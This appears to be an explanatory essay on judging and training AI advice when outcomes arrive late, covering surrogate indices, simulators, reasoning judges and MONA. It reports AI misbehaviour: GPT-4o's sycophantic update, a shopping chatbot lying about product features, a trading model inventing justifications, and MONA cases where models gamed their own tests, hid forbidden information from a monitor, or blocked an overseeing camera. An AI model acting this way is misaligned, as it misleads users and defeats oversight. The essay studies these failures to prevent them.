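If a drug lowers blood pressure, and lower blood pressure prevents strokes, a doctor can judge the prescription from a reading after a few weeks. A trainer could likewise judge financial advice by something measurable within days, such as whether the client acted on it or was satisfied with it. This removes the delay, but the trainer then has to know how the early signal relates to the final outcome. An insurance adjuster's estimate of an open claim is also an early signal, but it is at least an attempt to predict the final cost, while a client's satisfaction measures something other than how the advice turns out.

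### What makes an early signal valid

Most early signals in use correlate with the final outcome, but that isn't enough. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a stricter criterion. Once the early signal is known, the treatment a patient received must give no further information about the final outcome. Let W be the treatment, S the signal, Y the final outcome and X what the researcher knew about the patient beforehand. For averages, the criterion implies:

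E[Y | S, X, W] = E[Y | S, X]

Two similar patients with the same blood pressure after treatment must therefore have the same risk of stroke, whether or not they took the drug. The criterion fails if the drug affects strokes other than through blood pressure. It can also fail if something unrecorded, such as exercise, affects both blood pressure and strokes.

A single signal rarely captures every effect of a treatment. Smaller classes, for example, may raise pupils' later earnings by improving their maths, language and social skills, and a maths test would miss two of these. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine several signals:

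1. In old data where the final outcomes are known, fit a model that predicts the final outcome from the early signals and background details. Its prediction is the surrogate index.
2. In a new experiment, measure the early signals and calculate the index for each person.
3. Subtract the control group's average index from the treated group's. The difference is the estimated effect on the final outcome.

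Suppose that, in the old data, each extra point in maths goes with a chance of finishing school that is 0.4 percentage points higher, and each extra point in reading with a chance that is 0.3 percentage points higher. If smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2, the estimated chance of finishing school rises by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.3 = 2.6 percentage points. The old data need not include anyone who received the new treatment, so a trainer could fit the index on data from clients of an earlier version of the model.

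The method makes three assumptions:

- Unconfoundedness: the treated and control groups are alike apart from the treatment, once the researcher adjusts for background. Random assignment ensures this.
- Surrogacy: the signals together meet Prentice's criterion.
- Comparability: people with the same signals and background have the same expected outcome in the old data and the new.

Athey and colleagues prove that no one can test these assumptions with the data the method uses, because the new data have no final outcomes and the old data don't record who received the treatment. The only real check is to wait for the outcomes and compare them with the method's estimates.

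### Checks against outcomes that have arrived

Athey and colleagues made this comparison for GAIN, a Californian job-training program from the 1980s. In Riverside County, 4,405 welfare recipients were eligible for the program and 1,040 formed a control group. The program raised the average employment rate over nine years by 6.4 percentage points. The researchers set aside Riverside's later results, fitted the index on 13,725 people from three other places, and estimated the nine-year effect from Riverside's first few quarters.

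| Quarters of data used | Average effect so far | Surrogate index |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |

The program's effect was large at first and then faded, so assuming that the early effect would last gave an estimate almost double the actual effect. The index came close with six quarters of data. Those quarters make up a sixth of the nine-year average, which helped a little, but most of the estimate was a prediction. It implies an average effect of 5.0 points over the remaining seven and a half years, and the actual figure was 5.3. With only one quarter of data, the index did worse than the simple average.

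With the full data, Athey and colleagues could also test the assumptions. Surrogacy roughly held after six quarters, but comparability failed. Employment among Riverside participants ended up about 1.1 points lower than among similar people elsewhere, a gap too large to be chance. The estimate was still accurate, probably because the gap affected the treated and control groups equally and canceled out when one was subtracted from the other. The estimate's precision comes from the surrogacy assumption. Without it, the same six quarters would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points.

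*Estimating long term treatment effects* repeats the GAIN exercise on nine long trials in development economics and finds that the index underestimated positive effects by 0.05 standard deviations on average. One likely reason is that some effects did not show up in any of the signals. A trainer using such an index would give too little credit to advice whose benefits appear only later. But the index's standard errors were about half as large as those from the actual long-term outcomes, because the index leaves out much of the random variation in people's later lives.

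In the largest check, *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (2023), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used 200 Netflix experiments that tested 1,098 variants of the company's recommendation algorithms. They predicted each variant's effect over 63 days from its first 14 days of data, then compared the predicted verdict (clearly better, clearly worse or no clear difference) with the verdict from the full 63 days. About 95% of the verdicts matched, but always predicting "no clear difference" would have matched around 79% of the time, because that share of variants had no clear effect at 63 days. The index found 65% of the variants that were clearly better. About a fifth of the variants it picked as clearly better had no clear effect, but none was clearly harmful.

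Netflix can accept missing a third of its improvements because shorter tests let it run more experiments. It would need only about 50% more to find the same number of improvements. But the signal and the outcome were the same measure, taken over 14 and 63 days, so the result is little evidence about signals of a different kind, such as satisfaction. For advice that takes twelve months to judge, the equivalent would be to count early failures for a little under three months.

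*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collects the experience of 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects rarely have opposite signs, and that an early reading of the final measure is often hard to improve on. They also acknowledged that little systematic evidence is public, because long experiments are expensive and companies reserve them for their most important changes.

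Fitting a surrogate index matters even when the early signal is part of the outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) trained rules for targeting customers. A rule trained to maximize revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat existing practice on 18-month revenue, but a rule trained on the surrogate index did.

### Updating before the final outcome arrives

The surrogate index uses signals from a fixed age, such as six quarters. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Spotify that updates its predictions every day. A bandit is a learner that repeatedly chooses among options and sees results only for those it chooses. Here the options are podcasts, and the final outcome is the number of days a listener returns to a podcast in the 60 days after discovering it.

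The system first learns from podcasts whose 60 days are over. It estimates the average pattern of listening, how much podcasts differ from it, and how strongly listening on one day predicts listening on each later day. For a new podcast, it starts with this pattern as a prior and revises it daily, much as Bornhuetter and Ferguson combine a prior with the claims so far. It also tracks the uncertainty of each prediction and uses it to draw one plausible value for each podcast. It then recommends the podcast with the highest value, so podcasts with little data are still sometimes recommended.

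Zhang and colleagues use mutual information to calculate how much partial records can help a learner. The mutual information, V, measures how much knowing the partial records reduces uncertainty about the final outcomes. If V is the same for all podcasts, their upper bound on regret is e^(−V) times the bound for a learner that waits for the final outcomes, so a V of 1 would cut the bound to 37%.

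In simulations with real listening records for 200 podcasts, a learner that used only whether people came back on the second day kept choosing badly. One that waited for complete results did about as badly until day 60. The system that updated daily on partial outcomes did only slightly worse than one that could see all 60 days immediately. Its advantage depended on a prior learned from earlier cases with complete outcomes. When the researchers replaced that prior with an uninformative one, the system did no better than the learner that waited.

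Spotify then ran a two-month live test against its existing system, which learned about a podcast only from listeners who had discovered it at least 60 days earlier. The new system, as tested, always showed the highest-ranked podcasts and did not deliberately try uncertain ones. For recently released podcasts, it produced over 50% more days of listening per recommendation shown, counted over the following 60 days. For all podcasts the gain was 7%, although slightly fewer recommendations led someone to try a new podcast. This is strong evidence because Spotify measured success by the 60-day outcome itself. But each of Spotify's historical podcasts had at least 2,400 listening records, and a trainer with only a few closed cohorts would have a much weaker prior.

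### When the signal improves and the outcome gets worse

The best-known failure of an early signal comes from the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). Extra heartbeats are common after a heart attack and are associated with a higher risk of sudden death. Several drugs suppress these beats, so doctors expected the drugs to save lives. CAST accepted only patients whose extra beats a drug had already suppressed, then randomly assigned them to the drug or a placebo.

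According to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study*, 63 of the 755 patients (8.3%) on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, died within an average of ten months, compared with 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. The drugs had reduced extra heartbeats, the early signal, in every one of these patients, but they also raised the risk of fatal heart rhythms, which the count of extra beats did not capture. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* argues that doctors have since applied the result too broadly, to patients with conditions the trial did not study, though the failure is not in doubt for the patients who took part.

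Statisticians speak of a surrogate paradox when a treatment improves an early signal, and a better signal goes with a better outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse. Suppose the trainer in the running example uses clients' satisfaction after a week as the early signal. In old data, 8% of the recommendations given to satisfied clients fail, compared with 13% of those given to other clients. A new version of the model is more reassuring and mentions fewer risks.

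| | Old version | New version, predicted | New version, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied clients per 1,000 | 600 | 800 | 800 |
| Failure rate, satisfied | 8% | 8% | 11% |
| Failure rate, not satisfied | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Failures per 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 120 |

The early signal predicts ten fewer failures, but twenty more occur. Satisfied clients still do better than dissatisfied ones under both versions, so the correlation between satisfaction and outcome doesn't reveal the error. Prentice's criterion is not met, because equally satisfied clients have different failure rates depending on which version advised them.

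Hidden causes can also mislead the trainer. Perhaps satisfied clients fail less often only because clients with secure incomes are both easier to satisfy and less likely to fail. Making other clients more satisfied would then prevent no failures, and the true figure would stay at 100. According to *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024), this kind of confounding makes estimates of long-term effects too high, and can hide a fall in long-term retention behind a rise in short-term engagement.

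One remedy is to learn the link between signal and outcome from past randomized experiments, by checking whether changes that raised the signal also improved the outcome. Sigerson and colleagues warn that if one group happens to contain more active users, it will score higher on both measures even if the change did nothing. Researchers can avoid this by splitting each experiment's users at random, then measuring the signal in one half and the outcome in the other. They still need at least as many long experiments as there are signals, and few companies have that many.

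Cancer drugs show how often a better early signal leads to a better outcome. The US Food and Drug Administration can grant a drug "accelerated approval" because it shrinks tumours or delays their growth, on condition that the company later confirms the benefit. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* examines 90 such approvals from 2012 to 2020. Later evidence showed longer survival for 27, there was no such evidence for 30, and the answer was unknown for 33. The success rate is therefore between 30% and 67%, depending on the unknown cases.

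Maestro Database's *Clinical benefit and regulatory outcomes of cancer drugs receiving accelerated approval* (2024) summarizes a study of 46 approvals from 2013 to 2017 that counted either longer survival or better quality of life as a benefit. After more than five years, 20 drugs had a confirmed benefit, 19 had improved neither, and 7 had no results yet. Even conversion to regular approval relied on early signals in 29 of 48 cases, so a drug can stay on the market without anyone having shown that patients live longer or better.

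Online platforms have also seen short-term effects reverse, mostly when they changed how much weight they gave to the quality of content. Sigerson and colleagues describe how Facebook switched off some of its quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a group of users. After a month these users were more active than others by most measures, but after two years they were less active. In another experiment, Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications. People spent less time on the app at first and more after a year. A trainer who judged either change after a month would have made the wrong choice.

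### Users' approval as an early signal

Chatbot developers collect an early signal at large scale when users rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and started withdrawing it three days later because it had made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

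OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT‑4o update had added a reward based on user ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

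Before the release, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update looked good, and a small group of users liked the new version. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because users had responded well. The experts' doubts were more independent evidence than the live test with users, which measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage. Those measures were much the same signal as the new reward, so the test was unlikely to show that approval had become a worse guide to what was good for users.

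The case is limited as evidence because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report how much the ratings contributed on their own. It also withdrew the update because of how the model behaved, without measuring what happened to people who followed the model's advice.

Anderson and colleagues argue that every provider should offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated on long-term well-being. Developers would follow up with users through established psychological questionnaires and judge a series of conversations as a whole. To avoid paternalism, the mode would let users choose whether the assistant simply carries out requests, thinks a problem through with them or challenges them, and users could always overrule it.

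A client's regret after two months would probably be a better signal than a thumbs-up, but for many decisions it would still be an early one. A client who has no regrets about a pension plan after two months may have many after ten years. The developer would have to find out how well regret at two months predicts regret later.

### Why training weakens the link

Using a signal to evaluate a model is safer than training the model to raise it, because training can change why the signal is high. Suppose satisfaction is the sum of an answer's quality and its charm, and that in old data the two vary equally and independently. An answer that scores one point higher on satisfaction is then half a point better in quality, on average. Now suppose charm is easier to improve, so training raises it by 3 points and quality by only 0.5. Satisfaction rises by 3.5 points, and the relationship in the old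 data predicts a quality gain of 1.75 points, more than three times the real gain.

Sigerson and colleagues give an example from online platforms, where engagement seven days after a change may predict engagement after 60 days. A team trying to raise the seven-day figure could send users a notification every seven days, which would bring people back on the day engagement is measured without improving the product. Using more signals makes this kind of gaming harder. Athey and colleagues suggest adding time spent on a seller's website to clicks on its advertisement, because clickbait attracts clicks from people who then leave. But a model trained on both signals may learn to raise both without improving the long-term outcome.

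The trainer can partly correct for this by re-estimating the link once newer cases have matured. When the first cohort of the reassuring version reaches twelve months, the data will show failure rates of 11% and 16%, and the corrected index will predict 120 failures per 1,000 instead of 90. By then the model will have given 12,000 recommendations, which will lead to about 240 more failures than the old version would have caused.

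Unfinished cases can give an earlier warning. If failures still appear at the usual pace, the new version should have about 60 visible failures per cohort at month 3, compared with 50 for the old one. Chance moves that count by seven or eight, so 10 extra failures in one cohort are weak evidence. Over three cohorts, the new version would have about 30 extra failures, compared with chance variation of about 13, which should be enough to make a trainer doubt the satisfaction scores.

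A re-estimated link still describes the version that gave the matured advice. If the trainer has kept optimizing for satisfaction since then, the current version may raise it in new ways. Sigerson and colleagues likewise report that an index tends to work only for the kind of change it was fitted on and goes out of date as those changes evolve. Companies also stop experiments that are clearly going badly, so they have little long-run data on harmful changes. A trainer could collect such data by randomly assigning a small share of clients to a fixed older version and following both groups for the full twelve months, though the clients given the older version may get worse advice.

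## Simulating the consequences or judging the reasoning

A trainer can also simulate the consequences of the advice or have a judge assess the reasoning behind it, without measuring what happens to the client.

### Rating advice with hindsight

Clients in the earlier example liked the reassuring model because they could not yet see how its advice would turn out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, point out that anyone who rates advice on the spot has to predict its consequences, and that the advice itself can make this prediction too optimistic. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, shows the evaluator an outcome first:

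1. The chatbot advises a user, who then makes a decision.
2. Another language model, the "world model", simulates the result of that decision.
3. The evaluator sees the results of two such conversations and picks the better one.
4. Training makes responses like the preferred ones more likely.

They tested this in a simulated shop. The chatbot had access to the price and eight features of each of three products, while the customer knew only what they needed, such as a television with 8K resolution. Buying a product without the required feature had a benefit of −1, and buying nothing had a benefit of 0. For a suitable purchase, the benefit was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,500 when $1,200 would have been enough gave 0.8. A large language model played the customer, the world model and the evaluator, so the training used no human ratings. The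 table shows the results for one small chatbot.

| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (−1 to 1) | Actual benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| The same, with a weaker world model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

The chatbot trained on immediate ratings learned to claim that products had features they lacked, while the one trained on ratings given in hindsight learned to admit when no product was suitable.

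Liang and colleagues then had 200 people use chatbots trained in these two ways. Their immediate ratings were almost equal, at 3.74 out of 5 for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings and 3.69 for the one trained with hindsight. Once buyers learned whether their purchase met the requirement, the ratings were 2.65 and 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the product, was 64% for the first chatbot and 23% for the second. This is good evidence that hindsight improves ratings, but weak evidence about outcomes that take a year, because the outcome in this shop was already in the product table.

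### Ninety simulated days of business

In SMB Bench, the simulator in *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, consequences build up over weeks. A model buys fruit and vegetables for a wholesaler for 90 days. It starts a new conversation each morning, and only the business records and its own notes carry over from earlier days. The wholesaler sells to walk-in shoppers and to six regular customers, such as restaurants. If stock runs short, the model can still fill a regular customer's order by buying the missing goods locally at about 2.5 times the wholesale price.

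Each of six businesses comes in three versions that look identical on the first day. In the normal version, incomplete deliveries do no lasting harm. In the customer-loss version, incomplete deliveries make regular customers order less in the following weeks. The supplier-shock version adds a cheap supplier that becomes unreliable on day 21.

Only 3 of 16 frontier models earned more on average than a fixed buying rule, which made $6,412 per 90-day quarter without adapting to changed conditions. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, made $7,749. A scripted expert made $10,795 using only information the models could also see.

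The researchers examined 323 quarters, run by nine of the models, in which regular customers could react to shortages. In 69 of them (21.4%), the model wrote that orders were falling because of its own incomplete deliveries. It also protected all six customers within three mornings in only 12 of those 69 quarters (3.7% of all 323). Grok 4.7 identified the cause in 26 quarters but never acted in time. However, the 3.7% excludes quarters in which a model protected everyone from the start and so had no loss to diagnose. Gemini 4 Argon, for example, had full protection in place by day 14.

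### Training from saved mornings

A trainer using a simulator can return to the same morning and try several alternatives, which isn't possible with real clients. To train Qwen3.8-27B, an open model, the researchers took runs by stronger models, restored the business to its state on a morning between days 60 and 85, and had Qwen finish the quarter four times. All four attempts had the same history and faced the same random events.

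An attempt scored 1 if it ended with more profit than the original run and 0 if it didn't or if it broke down. Each attempt's training weight was its score minus the group's average, divided by that average. If one attempt in four succeeded, the success got a weight of +3 and each failure got −1. Only 8 of the 16 mornings used had both successes and failures and so contributed to the training.

Simpler methods had failed. When the researchers rewarded single purchasing decisions, the model's score on those decisions rose but its 90-day profit fell, because products share delivery fees, storage and cash. When they trained an earlier Qwen model to copy the recorded actions of the most profitable runs, 17 of 24 test runs broke down, mostly because of malformed commands. Rewards in dollars were also misleading, because one breakdown counted as a loss of about $65,000 and made three poor attempts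 look excellent by comparison.

The final test used a business left out of training. The model ran it for 12 quarters before training and 12 after, with the same instructions.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per quarter | −$5,984 | −$4,495 |
| Quarters with losses above $10,000 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 1 of 12 (8%) |
| Reversals of customer protection per quarter | 5.8 | 1.0 |
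| Recognition of the effects of empty shelves | 84.7% | 85.6% |

The extra profit of $1,489 has a standard error of $1,133, so it could be due to chance, as could the difference of two severe losses. The clearest change was that the model reversed its decisions less often: it detected problems about as often as before but was much less likely to withdraw protection halfway through a quarter.

### How a simulator's errors become lessons

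The researchers instructed the model to protect every regular customer from the first day, a policy they drew from the four training businesses. In the normal version of the test business, where shortages did no lasting harm, this policy contributed to an average loss of $3,557, while GPT-6 Astra made $5,218. A model trained in a simulator whose customers are less forgiving than real ones would follow the same expensive policy in a real business. The researchers consulted wholesalers and fitted shoppers' demand to public data, but they set their own rule for losing customers and have not tested the trained model in a real company.

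Liang and colleagues argue that errors in their world model are less harmful because the model isn't given the chatbot's conversation, so nothing the chatbot says can make the predictions more favorable. This removes a reason to mislead the user, but the advice can still be wrong. Suppose one kind of advice fails 15% of the time and another 10%, but the world model predicts that the first will fail only 8% of the time. Evaluators will prefer the first kind, and the chatbot will learn to recommend it without any deception. Liang and colleagues also prove that hindsight ratings approach the ideal as the simulation covers more time, but the proof addresses only consequences after the simulation ends, not errors during it.

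Training also tends to steer the model towards outputs that the simulator overrates. Suppose ten kinds of advice all fail 10% of the time, and the simulator's estimates are typically off by two percentage points. The best-looking kind will then appear to fail only about 7% of the time, and the model will learn to prefer it even though it is no better than the others.

Simulators built from language models have their own weaknesses. *CEO-Bench* (2026), another simulated business, runs on fixed rules because a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for promises the agent could never keep. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such simulators, describes how their responses become less realistic when an agent reaches situations missing from the simulator's training. *EnvSimBench* (2026) warns that the agent then learns from corrupted rewards. New kinds of advice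 are the most likely to create situations the simulator wasn't trained on.

Even so, simulated training sometimes works better than real training. The survey cites a case in office tasks, where simulated feedback may have helped by being more consistent. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports another in web search, where the researchers could deliberately create difficulties that seldom occur in practice. The gains shrank when the simulator lacked a detailed description of the starting situation. For a financial adviser, that description would have to include the client's debts, health and family plans, much of which the client may not have mentioned.

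Whether a simulation helps a judge also depends on how accurate the judge is without it. *Augur* (2026) tested language models on 50 cases about reactions to product and policy changes, with and without a simulation of those reactions. GPT-5.2 was right 46% of the time without the simulation and gained 20 percentage points with it. Claude Opus was right 84% of the time without it and lost 4 points. The average gain was below the 6 points that the researchers had set in advance as the threshold for a useful effect. Simulation therefore seems most useful to weak judges, which are probably also the least able to detect errors in the simulation.

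### Rewarding sound reasoning

A judge can instead assess whether the advice was reasonable given what the model knew at the time. This feedback is available immediately, and it gives lucky guesses less credit than scoring by outcome alone would.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-R1*, combined such a judge with real outcomes. They trained a small model to pick Chinese stocks from daily news and rewarded it according to the return over the next ten days, relative to the market. The judge, another language model, gave a score s between 0 and 1 for whether the evidence supported the reasoning, whether the decision followed from the reasoning, and whether the decision fitted the evidence. For a return r, the reward was:

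r × (0.5 + s) for a gain, and r × (2 − s) for a loss

A gain of 4 therefore received a reward of 6 with perfect reasoning and 2 with the worst, while a loss of 4 received a penalty of 4 with perfect reasoning and 8 with the worst. The formula treats gains and losses differently because simply multiplying the return by the reasoning score (r × s) would reduce the penalty for a loss when the reasoning was bad. A model trained with that simpler reward reasoned worse on losing trades, with an average score of 0.58, than on profitable ones, where it averaged 0.71.

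| Training | Return, China | Reasoning score, China | Hallucination rate, China | Return, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.6% | 0.90 | 1.9% | 16.9% |
| Returns only | 37.6% | 0.44 | 22.5% | 12.6% |
| Returns and reasoning | 37.8% | 0.97 | 0.1% | 15.3% |

Training on returns alone made the model invent justifications for its choices, and adding the judge prevented this. The evidence that better reasoning led to better decisions is weaker. The judge made almost no difference to returns in China, and no trained version beat the untrained model on American stocks. The test also covered only four months, and the reasoning score was part of the training objective.

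### Approving each step

Judging each step doesn't remove the influence of distant results if training also passes later rewards back to earlier steps. The model then learns steps that look good to the judge and also set up a high score later, whether or not the judge would approve of how they do it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose cutting this connection. Their method, from Google DeepMind, is called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. It changes what each step of a task earns:

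- ordinary training: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + an overseer's approval

The approval is the overseer's own estimate of how useful the step will be later, and it must not depend on what happens afterwards. The model can still learn long-term plans, but only those whose steps make sense to the overseer.

Suppose a model advises clients every month and earns a reward for each client who reports no failure by month 12. Ordinary training could teach it to recommend, in month 3, an investment whose value nobody will assess until month 13, and to discourage the client from asking questions in month 11. Each message might look harmless. Under MONA, the reward for the month-3 message doesn't depend on the month-12 report, so the model has no incentive to prepare for that report.

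Farquhar and colleagues compared the two kinds of training in three settings, with the same feedback on each step:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then the program itself. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that bad code passed them. With MONA, the measured reward was lower, but the code did better on independent tests.
- A language model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from its summaries alone, while a monitor penalized any mention of a personal characteristic that it was supposed to ignore. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide this information in the tone of the summary. With MONA, it didn't.
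- In a simple grid world, an agent earned a reward for pushing a box into a hole, and a camera ended the task after the first one. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera and push in a second box. With MONA, it pushed in one box and stopped.

The broader safety argument is that training on distant results can produce plans that nobody understands. In a game of Go, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. The rules of Go define winning exactly, so a strange plan that wins is a good plan. But the recorded result of financial advice is an imperfect measure of how the client did, so a strange plan with a high score may be excellent or may exploit a flaw in the measurement, and the overseers may be unable to tell which. A model that has never been rewarded for distant results has less incentive to pursue such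 plans, though Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that it could still find one by accident or learn the tendency elsewhere in its training.

They also object to hindsight feedback like that of Liang and colleagues. In another loan experiment, they based each summary's approval on the decision a separate, fixed model made from it. The hidden signals returned, because a summary that steered this second model towards the profitable decision earned more approval. Simulated outcomes could bring back the same incentive, although a model can't learn to exploit anything the simulator leaves out.

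MONA, however, does not stop a model from flattering the user in a single answer, which is the problem hindsight feedback addresses. Farquhar and colleagues would rely on better oversight of single answers for that. They intended MONA for models whose plans people can no longer check, and did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they considered ordinary monitoring sufficient.

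### The limits of the judge's foresight

The main drawback of relying on approval is that the model learns only what its overseer can recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA finds the best possible strategy if the overseer's foresight is perfect. If the approval reflects the results an expert would achieve from each point onwards, the model does at least as well as the expert. But the model would probably never learn a move like AlphaGo's, because no overseer would have approved of it.

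A judge can also be wrong. If it estimates that some advice fails 8% of the time when the true rate is 15%, the model will keep learning to give that advice, no matter how many clients lose money. Training on real outcomes would eventually correct this mistake, but training only on the judge's approval would not.

Replacing a perfect judge with a trained one may also greatly reduce performance. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested this replacement in the grid world. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5% of cases with ordinary training. With MONA and a perfect judge, it never cheated and did what was intended 99.9% of the time. With the best trained judge, it didn't cheat either, but it did what was intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath's training runs were hundreds of times shorter than the originals, so the agent may not have learned enough to succeed or to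 cheat.

Judges therefore need late outcomes too, at least to check their predictions. The trainer could ask the judge for a probability of failure whenever the model gives advice, then compare these forecasts with the results twelve months later. If the judge predicted an 8% failure rate for 1,000 recommendations and 100 failed, that would be 20 more failures than predicted. Chance typically moves the count by about nine, so this would be fairly good evidence that the judge is too optimistic. For one kind of advice with only 100 cases, the same rates would give 10 failures against a predicted 8, which would be almost no evidence of this.

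This check needs far fewer outcomes than training on every result, but it partly restores the connection that MONA removes. If the model has learned to discourage complaints, its clients will report fewer failures, and a judge corrected with those reports will learn to approve of the messages that discouraged complaints. The trainer could reduce this risk by checking the judge on advice from human advisers, or by having auditors find out what happened to a sample of clients.

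## What late outcomes say about financial, medical and strategic advice

Even a correct final outcome can be weak evidence about the advice behind it. Suppose a trainer must wait twelve months to see whether a recommendation succeeds, and thinks it equally likely to be the kind that fails 10% of the time or the kind that fails 15% of the time. If it fails, the odds that it is the worse kind are multiplied by 15/10, so the probability rises from 50% to 60%. If it succeeds, the odds are multiplied by 85/90, and the probability falls only to 48.6%.

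### Outcome bias

People read too much into a single result. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave 20 students short descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate each decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician chose a bypass operation that kills 8% of patients but would relieve a man's chest pain and add five years to his life expectancy. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician knew the same facts both times. Across all the matched cases, a good outcome raised the rating by 0.70.

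*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the bypass case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one ending. Ratings differed between the endings by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations. Among participants who said outcomes should not count, the difference was still 0.64. Telling human raters to ignore the result is therefore probably not enough. A trainer who wants them to judge the reasoning should collect their ratings before they learn what happened.

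Outcomes are still legitimate evidence in some situations. Baron and Hershey give the example of drawing cards from an unfamiliar deck, where each card is some evidence of the proportion of red ones. Training on many similar recommendations works the same way, because good and bad luck average out. To tell failure rates of 10% and 15% apart, the trainer needs about 350 finished cases at each rate. With that many, the expected difference is two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out chance.

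Whether a trainer can collect that many useful cases depends on the field:

| | Investment | Medicine | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical delay | Days for a trade, decades for a pension plan | Days in intensive care, years for chronic disease | Years to decades |
| Noise | Very high, because market movements hide skill | Moderate to high, because patients differ in severity | High, often with no agreed measure of success |
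| Comparable cases | Many, but their results move together | Many for common diseases, few for rare ones | Few |
| Random assignment | Possible between reasonable options | Possible between treatments that doctors consider acceptable | Seldom possible for major decisions |

### How long it takes to detect investment skill

Suppose an adviser beats the market by an average of 2 percentage points a year, and this excess return typically varies by 4 points from year to year. Dividing the average μ by the variation σ gives the information ratio, here 0.5. If the years are independent, the standard error of the average after T years is σ/√T. The t-statistic, which is the average divided by its standard error, is therefore:

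t = μ / (σ/√T) = information ratio × √T

Wealthfront's *Quantifying Investing Skill* quotes a standard textbook table in which a ratio of 0.5 puts a manager in the top quarter and a ratio of 1.0 in the top tenth. The expected value of t reaches 2 after 16 years for a ratio of 0.5 and after four years for a ratio of 1.0. About half of such advisers would still fall short of 2 after those periods. An adviser with a ratio of 0.5 would need about 32 years to have an 80% chance of reaching it. Over a single year, a manager with no skill has a 17% chance of reaching a ratio of 1.0 by luck, according to the investment site Firstlinks.

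Measuring returns monthly instead of yearly doesn't shorten the wait. The average monthly excess return is a twelfth of the yearly one, but the standard deviation shrinks only by a factor of √12. Each month is therefore weaker evidence than a year, which exactly cancels the benefit of having twelve times as many observations.

Adding clients provides less information than it would if their results were independent, because a rising or falling market affects all of them at once. If each pair of clients' results has a correlation of 0.1, even an unlimited number of clients provides only as much information as ten independent ones. This is less of a problem for forecasting questions about unrelated events, like many of those Turtel and colleagues used.

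Researchers have tried for decades to separate skill from luck among fund managers. They usually measure skill by alpha, the return beyond what a fund's exposure to the market and other broad factors would have earned. In 2010, Barras, Scaillet and Wermers estimated that after costs, 75% of American funds had zero alpha, 24.4% negative and 0.6% positive.

Andrikogiannopoulou and Papakonstantinou (2019), in *Reassessing False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, tested the method behind those estimates on simulated funds whose true alphas they knew. It classified 65% of the funds with an alpha of 2% or −2% a year as having zero alpha. Adding more funds did not change its accuracy. Longer records improved it, but so slowly that even 200 years of data might not be enough. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2020), in a reply also titled *Reassessing false discoveries in mutual fund performance*,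 found that the error rate at 2% fell to 32% when the data ran to 2018.

Two other well-known studies used similar data and reached opposite conclusions. Kosowski and colleagues found in 2006 that a substantial fraction of funds beat the market. Fama and French (2010), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross‐Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that few earn enough to cover their costs. Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, traced the disagreement to the studies' statistical methods. Kosowski and colleagues' method too often finds skill when no fund has any, while Fama and French's tends to miss skill that exists. With corrected methods, the evidence falls somewhere between the two. A trainer with one year of returns from an adviser model has much less evidence than any of these researchers had.

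### Language models and market returns

Developers who train models on returns try to reduce the noise in the reward. *Trading-R1* (2025) subtracts the market's return over the same period, so a model gets no credit for a general rise. *AlphaQuanter* (2025) blends returns over several horizons. *FinSMART* (2026), which trains a model to judge whether news is good or bad for a stock, uses only returns from the day of publication. In one dataset, market-adjusted same-day returns differed by about 5.0% between positive and negative articles, but by only 0.3% when the researchers shifted the returns by one trading day. Same-day returns give a much clearer reward, but the model learns to recognise news that the market is already reacting to, which is of limited use to an investor who reads it that evening.

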